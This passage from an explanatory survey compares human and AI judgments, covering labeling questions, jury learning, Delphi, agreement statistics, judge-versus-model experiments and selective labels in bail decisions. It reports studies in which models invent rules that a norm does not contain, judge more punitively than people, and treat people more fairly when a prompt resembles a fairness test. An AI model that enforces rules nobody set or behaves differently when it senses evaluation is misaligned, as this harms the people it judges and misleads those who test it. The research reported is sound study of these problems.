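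When items were tested individually, 37.8% of the meals received significantly different labels in the two conditions, but only 3.5% of the comments did. The researchers tested at the 5% level, which can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the figure for comments is little evidence of a difference on its own. Unfortunately, comments are the closest of the four to real content moderation. The gap between conditions was usually wider on hard cases. Among meals where disagreement between the descriptive labelers was at least 20%, about 63% received significantly different labels.

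### Why the answers differ

Part of the gap could arise because three questions give a worker three chances to say yes. Someone who wrongly says yes to each feature one time in ten will produce a violation 27% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because workers in the descriptive condition were also more likely to report 11 of the 12 features when each was analyzed separately.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether the people who read the code judged differently because they knew more about the setting. What counts as high skin exposure, for example, may depend on whether one imagines an office or a beach. They added a third condition that asked the factual questions but described the setting, for instance by saying that the clothes were for an office or school. The answers still differed significantly from the normative ones. For meals and dogs, the description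 made no significant difference.

The wording did not explain the gap either. Asking whether an item complied with the code, rather than whether it violated it, did not significantly change the verdicts. Asking about the features before the verdict also made no significant difference, although earlier research on mock jurors had found that this order can matter.

The researchers hypothesize that people weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the rules may lead to its owner losing a home, while wrongly calling it large only misdescribes the dog. The threshold formula for bail decisions shows how this could work. Suppose a worker is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the worker says yes. If a wrongful accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 67% and the same worker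 says no. The hypothesis fits the finding that close calls tended to go in the owner's favor, but the experiment didn't measure how bad workers considered each mistake. Zewe, in *Study*, an MIT News article, quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens."

### What the model learns from each kind of label

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items with normative labels. They used ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT, a small language model, for text. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often flagged items that people thought acceptable. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

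For comments, replacing ALBERT with a larger model improved accuracy by about 2%, while keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels improved it by about 5.5%. Results on the comments varied considerably between training runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The researchers also chose items that arguably had at least one forbidden feature. A platform's ordinary traffic would contain far more easy cases, so the average gap there would probably be smaller.

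Zewe reports a suggestion that a model trained on descriptive labels could also lead to higher bail or longer sentences, but this goes well beyond the experiment. Developers fit tools such as COMPAS to arrest records, not to workers' answers about what a picture contains, and those records have different faults. The finding applies more directly to moderation, dress codes and exam proctoring, where Balagopalan and colleagues found examples of systems built on descriptive labels. They recommend that developers disclose the exact question they asked labelers, and that anyone buying a model test it on normative labels collected where they will use it. Further training on a small number of normative labels might also help.

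### Language models that can read the rule

ResNet-50 and ALBERT are now old models, and they learned the standard from the labels alone, without access to the codes. A modern language model can be given the rule itself, which might seem to eliminate the labeling problem.

There is some evidence that it helps. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compared models' verdicts with people's intuitions about whether somebody had broken a rule. Like people, the models responded to both the rule's wording and its purpose. This held when the researchers changed the instructions and the answer scale, and for smaller, cheaper models that a court or platform might use in bulk. On one set of stories, however, the models gave the wording more weight than the researchers had expected. A model with that tendency would be poor at reviewing the pet caption, which broke the purpose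 of Facebook's rule but apparently not its text.

Models that have read a rule may also still be less lenient than people. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) asked models how people would feel and act after somebody broke a social norm. People preferred restraint, while the models' answers were consistently more punitive and more in favor of intervening. Open-source models also overestimated how much shame and guilt a violator would feel. The 2023 models were similarly harsh, but descriptive labels may not be the cause here.

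Some researchers have models infer a norm from interaction. *NormGym* (2026) tested this with 50 norms, comparing each model's statement of the norm with the real one. Models often added rules that the norm neither included nor implied. Stronger models tended to state more rules, and Claude Opus 5 frequently gave four or more, but longer lists were not necessarily more accurate. A model reviewer that enforced its invented rules would report violations that people would not.

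None of these experiments repeats the 2023 one by training a current model on both kinds of label. The closest is *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), which asked six models descriptive and normative versions of the same questions across 697 scenarios. It tests whether a model favors a privileged or a marginalized candidate, for instance for housing, so it can't show whether factual labels still make models harsher. For now it seems safer to assume they might.

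### Whose labels count

If labels are decided by majority vote and three of five people find a comment acceptable, the model learns that it is acceptable. The training data doesn't record that two people disagreed, or that they were, for example, the only two women. Majority voting works well enough when labelers disagree by accident, such as when one misses a cat in the corner of a photograph, but less well when they disagree because the comment is about some of them.

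*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) studied a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. When the ratings were reduced to toxic or not toxic, two people rating the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time. Some researchers keep all the labels and train a model to predict the split, for example that 40% of people would call a comment toxic. A platform using the model must still decide whether 40% is enough to treat the comment as toxic, and whether it matters who those people are.

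Jury learning makes this an explicit choice. The model predicts how each labeler would rate a new comment, and the developer chooses what kinds of people sit on a jury, usually of 12. Suppose 100 people, 75 white and 25 Black, labeled posts for a platform and would vote on the pet caption as follows.

| | White labelers for removal | Black labelers for removal | Total for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
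| All 100 labelers | 25 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 45 of 100 |
| Average jury with six seats each | 2 of 6 | 4.8 of 6 | 6.8 of 12 |

A majority vote of all the labelers leaves the post up, but the average jury takes it down, even though the labelers' opinions are the same in both cases. Juries vary because each is drawn at random from the two groups. In this example, 58% of possible juries would vote to remove the post, 24% would tie and 18% would leave it up. Gordon and colleagues' system draws many juries, adopts the median jury's result, and reports how often the others differed, so a moderator can see that this case was close.

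Predicting the votes is the hard part, because none of the jurors has seen the new comment. The model combines the comment's text with what it has learned about each labeler and the labeler's groups, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. On the dataset's scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary model missed individual ratings by 0.90 on average. A version that used the labelers' groups but not their individual histories missed by 0.81, and the full model missed by 0.61. So people's groups explained part of their disagreement, but their individual histories explained much more. The ordinary model was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black labelers and 0.83 for Asian labelers. The full model nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62.

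To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit and analyzed the juries that 16 of them chose. The original pool of labelers was 74% white. The juries had 2.9 times the pool's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people, who were a tiny fraction of the pool. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of an ordinary model's decisions, mostly on comments the labelers had disagreed about.

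These simulated jurors only cast predicted votes, whereas real jurors talk to one another and sometimes change their minds. A developer can also search for a jury that will give the verdict they want, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a model with racist jurors will be racist. They suggest that platforms publish the makeup of their juries so that users can object, as lawyers can when the other side removes a juror. They also worry that a platform could blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility.

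Selecting better jurors doesn't correct for a poorly chosen question. The people in this dataset rated how toxic a comment was, but they weren't shown a rule and asked whether the comment broke it. If Balagopalan and colleagues are right, even a perfectly representative jury could judge comments more harshly than its members would if they knew they were deciding what to remove.

### Treating similar people similarly

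Labels tell a model about one case at a time, but many complaints about fairness are comparisons. A rejected applicant wants to know why someone just like her got the loan. Individual fairness is the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly. In its usual mathematical form, the gap between two people's scores must be no larger than the distance between them:

|score(x) − score(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

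Here d measures how different x and y are in the respects that matter for the decision. The bank cannot look this up. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, note that group statistics are easier to calculate because there is no generally accepted way to define similarity between individuals.

One solution is to derive the distance from people's judgments about pairs. Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 100, and a panel agrees that only late payments and years in the current job should count. The panel says that two applicants who differ only by five years in the job should score at most 5 points apart, which makes each year worth 1 point. It allows a gap of up to 20 points between two applicants who differ only by two late payments, which makes each late payment worth 10. The scores of two new applicants who differ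 by one late payment and three years in the job may then be up to 13 points apart, so a model that scores them 70 and 50 treats them unfairly. Two applicants who differ only in nationality are at distance zero and must get the same score.

With more features and more people, researchers would fit the weights to many such answers, which would conflict. Someone who knows that women often change jobs after having children may refuse to count years in the job at all. Asking about pairs therefore turns an abstract dispute about similarity into a series of concrete ones, which people may find easier to discuss but will not necessarily resolve. A model can also meet the requirement badly by giving everyone the same score. And if one group has more late payments because lenders used to charge it more, scores based on the panel's weights will still reflect those higher charges.

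Some methods infer people's standard of fairness from their judgments of models, without asking them for a distance. Researchers show people a model's decisions and ask them to correct the ones that seem unfair, or show them several models and ask which gives the best results. These tasks are easy for participants, but researchers usually assume that the participants' idea of fairness is one they have already listed.

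### Criteria from the people affected

Luo and colleagues tried to avoid that assumption by having people build their own tests. In their February 2026 study, 18 people without AI training, 12 of whom had been approved for a loan before, examined a model that classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The data came from 1,000 German credit records with 20 features each, and the model was right 76% of the time. Each session lasted about 90 minutes.

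Participants began by saying in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained eight existing metrics, including demographic parity, equalized odds and two measures of individual fairness. Participants then turned their ideas into criteria a computer could check by choosing one of the metrics, combining several or writing a new one, and they set their own limit on how much unfairness was acceptable. The software tested the model against each person's criteria during the session, and the researchers helped where the software fell short.

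One participant wrote a test that measured how often the model correctly classified foreign workers who were good credit risks despite having been late in paying off earlier debts. A standard check for bias against foreign workers would not single out this group. Participants could also set rules for how the model reached its decisions, such as requiring that gender make no contribution and that being a foreign worker matter less than credit history. These rules concern procedural fairness, which is about how a decision is made, whereas the three main group metrics concern its results. Participants created criteria of both kinds.

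Luo and colleagues found that people developed their ideas of fairness as they looked at the features the model used. This is a reason to show people a real model before asking them for criteria, but it also means the criteria depend on what the bank happened to record. A participant who never saw a field for childcare might not think to ask about it. Seeing the eight metrics first may also have influenced participants, although the researchers told them to treat the metrics only as examples, and people in a pilot study said the metrics had not affected what they created.

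A very specific test also runs short of data. The researchers held back a fifth of the records, or 200 people, for testing, and only some of them would be foreign workers with late payments who turned out to be good risks, so one or two decisions could change the result. The harder problem is what a bank should do with 18 sets of criteria. Some may be mathematically incompatible, as equalized odds and predictive parity usually are, and a method for collecting criteria does not determine whose should prevail.

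### Delphi and its critics

Delphi was an ambitious attempt to teach a model human judgment without giving it criteria. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put it online in October 2021, and it gave a moral verdict on almost anything a visitor typed. It answered that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) reports that the public sent it more than four million queries.

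Researchers trained the model Delphi on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, which they compiled from existing datasets and called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Much of the material came from Reddit posts, and the judgments came mainly from educated white Americans doing paid online work. When labelers disagree, a model trained this way does best by learning what proportion of them gave each answer, so its most likely answer is the majority's.

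Delphi matched the human label on 92.8% of new situations from the same bank. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, both now old models. Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on well over a million answers from the same sources. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples.

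In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues responded to Delphi the month after its release. Some of their objections concern the data. For example, Delphi labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad," which is sound medical advice but not really a moral verdict. Their main objection would apply even if the data were perfect. In a conference paper expanding the argument, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), they argue that predicting people's verdicts is different from making moral judgments, and that Delphi's creators confused the two.

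Talat and colleagues compare Delphi's use of many workers' moral judgments with a famous contest in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess came very close because the ox had a weight and people's errors canceled out. Moral judgments have no such measurement against which to check the average, and a majority can be prejudiced, as it is against Roma in parts of Europe. A survey would only describe such views, but when a system answers "it's okay" to a question about an act, its answer is a verdict on what is permissible, whatever its makers intended. Talat and colleagues add that moral views improve through argument, as they did over slavery, and that nobody can argue with Delphi. The workers who supplied the judgments don't know how the model uses them, and no one person holds the view in its answers or is accountable for it.

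Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi is descriptive. They say they published the Norm Bank as a record of what particular people thought, not necessarily as an endorsement, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They deliberately included manners and customs because some psychologists see no coherent line between moral and social norms. They also argue that researchers have less room to impose their own values when a model learns from many people's judgments than when researchers write down principles for it.

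The researchers who built Delphi largely agree with their critics about prejudice. Their approach comes from Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later added that principles of justice must sometimes overrule those judgments. Delphi learns from people's judgments but has no such principles to overrule them. To add some, the researchers built a hybrid system that breaks a situation into parts and gets Delphi's judgment of each. It combines these judgments with ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill," and looks for the conclusion that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on deliberately provocative questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, and 2% worse on ordinary ones.

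One of their own tests suggests that the line between describing and prescribing is harder to maintain than they claim. They gave Delphi about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property," covering 213 kinds of people, and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have the right, the figure fell to 0.2%. Perhaps Delphi had learned, as they suggest, that the world falls short of people's ideals. If so, some of its "errors" accurately described what people believe about the world, and calling them errors holds Delphi to a moral standard that it did not get from the crowd.

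The hybrid partly addresses the complaint that nobody can argue with the machine. A user can see which rule or part of the situation produced a verdict, and a developer can change the rule. But the verdicts on the parts still come from Delphi, and someone who thinks one of them is wrong can learn only that the model predicts most labelers would disagree.

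## How is disagreement between people and models measured?

Delphi's score of 92.8% is an agreement rate, the share of cases on which a model and people give the same verdict. This is the simplest way to compare them, but it can be misleading when most cases are easy. A moderator and a model that each leave nearly every post alone will agree on nearly all of them, even if they never object to the same post.

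### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a moderator and a model review the same 100 posts.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator flags | 2 | 4 |
| Moderator does not flag | 4 | 90 |

The person and the model agreed on 92 of the 100 posts, but neither flagged 90 of those. They agreed on two of the ten posts that at least one of them flagged.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. The moderator and the model each flag 6% of posts. If they did so independently, both would flag 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%, and neither would flag 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.36%. Chance alone would therefore make them agree on 88.72% of posts. Kappa divides their actual improvement on chance by the largest possible improvement:

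κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two deciders flag the same share of cases, kappa is the share of verdicts one would have to copy from the other, flagging the rest at random at its usual rate, to produce the same agreement. Here the model agrees with the moderator as often as if it had copied 29% of the moderator's verdicts and guessed the rest.

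The same agreement rate can give a very different kappa. If both deciders flagged 46 posts, each alone flagged four and neither flagged 46, they would again agree on 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) describes this as the kappa paradox and warns against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms. One alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently. For the table above, it estimates chance agreement at 11.28% and gives a score of 0.91. The two coefficients can look contradictory because AC1 stays close to raw agreement, while kappa falls when the rare flags don't match. The four counts are more useful than either coefficient, because a reader can calculate both from them and see how few posts are involved.

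With so few flags, kappa is also unstable. If the moderator and the model still flagged six posts each but had three in common instead of two, kappa would be 0.47, and with one in common it would be 0.11. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing 100 cases at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa. After repeating this many times, researchers can report the range that contains 95% of the results.

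### People as the yardstick

Cohen's kappa compares two deciders, but most datasets have more. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several. Suppose three moderators vote on ten posts. All three vote to remove four posts and keep three, and on each of the remaining three posts, only one moderator votes for removal. When the vote is split, one of the three possible pairs of moderators agrees, so average agreement between pairs is 80%. Half of the 30 votes are for removal, so chance agreement is 50%. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.6.

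Krippendorff's alpha divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. With a small correction for sample size, it comes to 0.61 here. Geijer and colleagues explain that Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of raters for every case and ignores any order among the answers. Alpha can handle missing ratings and ordered scales, so on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4 it can treat 3 and 4 as closer together than 0 and 4.

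Agreement among people is a reasonable standard for judging how well a model agrees with them. If moderators agree with one another 80% of the time, it would be strange to demand that a model agree with each of them 95% of the time. But researchers often compare the model with the majority verdict, which is easier to match than any one person's. The average moderator in this example matches the majority on 90% of posts, partly because each moderator's own vote counts toward it. A model that matched the majority on 85% of posts would look better than the moderators if compared with the 80% figure, even though it matched the majority less often than the average moderator did.

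The same problem affects a comparison in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of sentencing. All the language models in the study deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence but suggests that properly prompted models may be more accurate. However, any person or model that gives sentences near the average will do well on this test, so the result is better evidence that the models are consistent than that they are right.

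Researchers now have formal tests of whether a model can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn to see which is closer to the remaining annotators. The model gets an allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it beats at least half of the annotators by a statistically significant margin. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead requires that agreement across all the annotations not fall meaningfully below the human level when the model is included. Both tests favor models that agree with the other annotators. In the first test, an annotator who often dissents is the easiest to beat because she is furthest from the others, so a model can pass while losing the views she was there to represent.

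### Who is harsher, and to whom

Neither an agreement rate nor kappa shows whether the person or the model was harsher. Suppose a judge and a risk tool assess the same 100 defendants from each of two groups, and the judge would detain 20 from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both would detain | 20 | 10 |
| Only the judge would detain | 0 | 10 |
| Only the tool would detain | 10 | 0 |
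| Both would release | 70 | 80 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |

If the court replaced the judge with the tool, detentions would rise from 20 to 30 in group A and fall from 20 to 10 in group B. The total would still be 40, so an official who checked only the agreement rate and the total would see nothing wrong. Kappa wouldn't help much either, because it is higher in group A (0.74), which the change would harm, than in group B (0.62).

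For each group, researchers can subtract the number of cases in which only the judge would detain from the number in which only the tool would. The result is +10 in group A and −10 in group B. This shows which group would gain and which would lose if the tool replaced the judge, but not whether the judge or the tool is unfair, since the judge may have been too lenient with group A. Checking the decisions against outcomes is also hard, because courts learn whether defendants reoffend only if they release them, a problem known as selective labels.

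Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, used a directional measure to compare models with their own earlier answers. They gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas, first without mentioning the race or gender of the people involved. They then added explicit labels such as "woman, Hispanic," and in a third version replaced the labels with a logic puzzle whose solution revealed the same identities. They separately counted how often models switched from their first answer to the option that was worse for the person described and how often they switched to the better one.

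On average, hiding the labels in a puzzle raised the rate of harmful switches by 4.4 percentage points and the rate of favorable ones by only 0.9. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models behave more fairly when a prompt resembles a fairness test. A puzzle also makes the task harder, but they argue that difficulty alone should have raised both rates. The shift also remained when they counted only correctly solved puzzles. However, three models, including GPT-4o, shifted in people's favor, and the harmful shift was consistent enough across models to be statistically significant only for women.

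### Comparing whole distributions

A majority label also doesn't show how divided people were. Suppose 95% of people call one comment toxic and 55% call another toxic. A model that estimates 95% for both agrees with the majority each time, but its estimate for the second comment is 40 percentage points too high.

Researchers can measure disagreement by comparing the full distribution of people's answers with the distribution a model predicts. If 50% of people would remove a post, 30% would put a warning label on it and 20% would leave it alone, while a model predicts 70%, 20% and 10%, the differences are 20, 10 and 10 points. Half their sum, 20 points, is the share of people who would have to change their answers for the prediction to be correct. A model trained by jury learning could be tested this way, since it predicts individual votes.

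General-purpose language models may be poor at predicting how judges will rule. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction in each of four versions of the war crimes appeal. It predicted 18 (72%) in three versions and 17 (68%) in the other. The share of real judges who upheld the conviction ranged from 40% to 100% across the versions.

Running a model many times shows how consistent its answers are, not how much people disagree, so it can't replace asking many people. In their second paper, Posner and Saran compare repeated runs to collecting several answers from one person.

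### Failing on the same cases

When the right answers are known, researchers can compare people's and models' mistakes as well as their verdicts. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each verdict was correct.

Suppose a loan officer and a model assess 100 loans whose outcomes the bank knows, and each is right about 80 of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would on average both be right about 64 loans and both be wrong about four, so chance agreement is 68%. If they share 12 mistakes, they are both right about 72 loans and both wrong about 12, so their observed agreement is 84%. Error consistency is then (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. If they shared no mistakes, error consistency would be −0.25, and they would be much better able to correct each other.

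Most of the evidence comes from image recognition. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that different image models made very similar mistakes. But on two of three kinds of altered image, the models' mistakes matched people's only slightly more often than chance would predict. Newer models do somewhat better, with values between 0.15 and 0.45 in *LAION-C* (2025). When Klein and colleagues reanalyzed older results with confidence intervals, the gap between people and models remained, but many of the reported differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise. Even with 400 images, the interval was about 0.2 wide.

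A low value may also reflect a difference in accuracy. Suppose the loan officer is right 80% of the time and the model 95%. Even if the officer also makes all five of the model's mistakes, they match on at most 85 of 100 loans. Chance agreement is 77%, so error consistency can't exceed 0.35. A model that is much more accurate than people will always score low on this measure. Klein and colleagues recommend using tests on which people get half the answers right. Error consistency then equals the share of copied responses, however accurate the model is.

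People and models can have high error consistency without sharing a method, because some cases are simply hard. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French language tests, compared essays that four models all scored correctly with essays that they all got wrong. Human raters were in exact agreement 78% of the time on the first group and 63% of the time on the second. The models and the raters evidently had trouble with many of the same essays, but perhaps for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general point with sorting programs, which can produce identical lists through different steps.

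### Comparing reasons

Researchers can try to compare criteria directly by asking people and models for their reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 short moral cases from an existing test set, 100 in each of five areas. Three people and seven language models judged each case under the same instructions. The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority verdict on 88 to 89% of cases.

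In two of the areas, everyday morality and duties, people and models could also choose from ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one person chooses harm and respect and another chooses harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is one third.

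| Average overlap in chosen principles | Everyday morality | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| Between people and models | 0.350 | 0.235 |
| Between the three strongest models | 0.687 | 0.478 |

The reasons given by people and models overlap little, especially given how often their verdicts match. But people's reasons do not overlap much with one another's either, and the first two rows differ by only 0.07 and 0.03. On these figures alone, a model's reasons differ from a person's only slightly more than another person's would. The figures for people and models also include the four weaker models. The similarity among the strongest models is more notable, because an organization that used several of them would get less variety of reasons than it would from several people.

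People and models differ more clearly in how often they give each reason. In the cases about duties, someone gives an excuse for not doing something, and the task is to decide whether the excuse is reasonable and explain why. The most common explanation among people was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9% of their answers), while among the strongest models it was that the matter was morally wrong (57.0%).

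In one case, somebody asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators labeled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labeled it morally wrong. Both labels are accurate, since stealing a car is wrong and has no bearing on the toll. The difference matters more when nobody has committed a crime. In another case, a person says he doesn't need to walk the dog because he walked it yesterday. All the annotators labeled this excuse irrelevant. Several models labeled it morally wrong, which seems the wrong label for a weak excuse, and one model accepted it.

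Machidon and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All the human answers came from a pool of five annotators with a broadly Central European background, so the "human" pattern may partly reflect those individuals or their region. The study used one set of instructions, and its cases were chosen for moral interest instead of sampled at random. Most importantly, a stated reason may not be the one that produced the verdict. Machidon and colleagues treat the models' explanations only as expressed reasons, and people's explanations need the same caution.

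In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's likeability affected the judges' rulings, but Posner and Saran report that none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations. In three of 31 cases, the judge's explanation supported the opposite ruling. Comparing only the explanations would have missed the main difference between the judges and GPT-4o.

### Changing one feature at a time

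A factor experiment shows what affects the verdicts of people and models without asking them to explain those verdicts. Researchers write several versions of a case that differ in one feature, give them to people and models, and compare how much the feature changes each group's verdicts.

*Judge AI* uses an experiment of this kind, a war crimes appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed. The appeal has four versions, which differ in the precedent and the defendant's attitude. Each judge decided one version, and GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

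| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 72% |

In all but the first of the four versions, the judges and GPT-4o gave fairly similar results, so a test without that version would have made them look much alike. But the two features affected them quite differently. Across both precedents, the judges upheld the conviction 93% of the time for the unsympathetic defendant and 56% of the time for the sympathetic one, a gap of 37 points. GPT-4o upheld it 84% and 90% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Changing the precedent from reversal to conviction raised GPT-4o's rate from 76% to 98%. The judges' rate fell from 86% to 65% despite the precedent for conviction, but there were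 only about eight judges per version, and Posner and Saran suspect that the small sample explains the drop.

They also tried to make GPT-4o more like the judges by telling it to take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no significant effect. The average gap between GPT-4o's rates and the judges' shrank from 21 points to 18, but this was because GPT-4o had stopped following precedent. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that a model's criteria have become more like people's.

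GPT-4o could not process the full trial documents, so it used summaries that may have left out the details that made a defendant sympathetic. Posner and Saran therefore reran the experiment with newer models. In eight runs, the models read the full documents. Sympathy had an effect in four of these, but in one of the four, the model upheld more convictions for the sympathetic defendant. Gemini 3 Pro read the full documents and still followed precedent and ignored sympathy, so the summaries can't fully explain GPT-4o's results. Gemini's rates differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average, almost three times GPT-4o's gap.

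In Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, judges and GPT-4.1, an old model, had nearly the same score on a car accident case for unrelated reasons. The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the driver and passenger lived, which was right under South Dakota's standard and wrong under Wyoming's rule. The judges tended to avoid Kansas law, which caps damages. They applied it in 31% of their decisions, although it was correct in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges wanted a badly injured passenger to receive full compensation. If so, their departures from the law were less random than one would guess from their 52% score.

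Factor experiments also have weaknesses. Wyoming's and South Dakota's tests differ in both how strict they are and which state's law they favor, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Posner and Saran also discuss a worry that changing one detail leads a model to assume others. For example, a model told that the driver was a paramedic might also assume he drove carefully, though people presumably make such assumptions too. When the researchers told GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy directly, it still followed the law every time.

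### When the form of the question changes the answer

Comparing people with models assumes that the model gives a consistent answer. Posner and Saran cite a study in which older models decided legal disputes. In up to half of the disputes, some models gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question in identical words. Changing the wording can also have large effects.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) examined yes-no bias in ten frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million trials. The basic method is to ask about the same action in opposite ways. Suppose a model says yes 80% of the time when asked whether it approves of breaking a promise to save a life, and yes 60% of the time when asked whether it opposes this. Its support for the action is 80% under the first wording and 40% under the second. The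 average, 60%, is a reasonable estimate of its view, and the 40-point gap comes from the form of the question.

Huang also varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to find the source of such gaps. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Most of the gap came from a preference for the word "no," and the rest came from a preference for whichever option was last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no gap and would have passed an ordinary check, but with neutral labels it strongly preferred whichever label stood for the affirmative answer. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias, and the newest models were not consistently better.

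A researcher who asks each question in only one form could mistake a model's preference for the word "no" for a moral disagreement with people. Huang found that letting models answer in their own words avoids much of this problem. A second model then recorded which course of action each answer favored. Models from two companies, each used for this step, agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. The recorded views also correlated well with the tested models' ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87).

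## When a person and a model disagree, who is right?

Even a careful measurement of disagreement doesn't show whether the person or the model was wrong. In bail cases, court records show whether a released defendant came to court, but for three reasons they can still make a poor model look better than a good judge, or the reverse.

### What court records leave out

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A risk tool estimates that each has a 25% chance of failing to appear in court and recommends releasing them all. The judge releases 60 and jails 40. Of the 60 released, 15 fail to appear, which is the 25% rate the tool predicted.

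This apparent success for the tool doesn't show what the other 40 would have done if released. If the judge chose them roughly at random, about ten would have failed to appear, and she jailed the other 30 unnecessarily. If she noticed something in court that wasn't in the files, perhaps 30 of the 40 would have failed to appear, and following the tool's advice would have tripled the number of no-shows from 15 to 45. Nobody can tell which is true, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done.

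Comparing a judge's decisions with a tool's runs into the problem of selective labels. As *The Selective Labels Problem* explains, the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because the judge's decisions determined which outcomes could be observed. Researchers can look up what happened when the judge released someone the tool would have jailed, but not when the judge jailed someone the tool would have released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that developers have the same difficulty when they train a model, because their training data includes outcomes only where a person's decision allowed them to be observed.

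A common shortcut is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation that used this assumption to estimate the effects of a sentencing tool in Virginia. In the simulation, following the tool lowered incarceration but slightly increased reoffending. If Virginia's judges had information that the tool lacked, the actual increase could have been larger.

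The judge may also have aims besides preventing the outcome the tool predicts. Suppose she thinks a failure to appear is four times as bad as a needless detention. Under the threshold formula for bail decisions, she should jail anyone whose risk is above 20%, which means all 100 defendants. But she may think a needless detention is twice as bad when the defendant is looking after small children alone. Her threshold for those parents is then 33%, so she releases them and jails everyone else. A researcher who has only the files sees her treat seemingly identical people differently and may conclude that she predicts badly, although she agrees with the tool about every defendant's risk. Economists call this the problem of omitted payoffs. The problem is worse in sentencing, which is not only about prediction.

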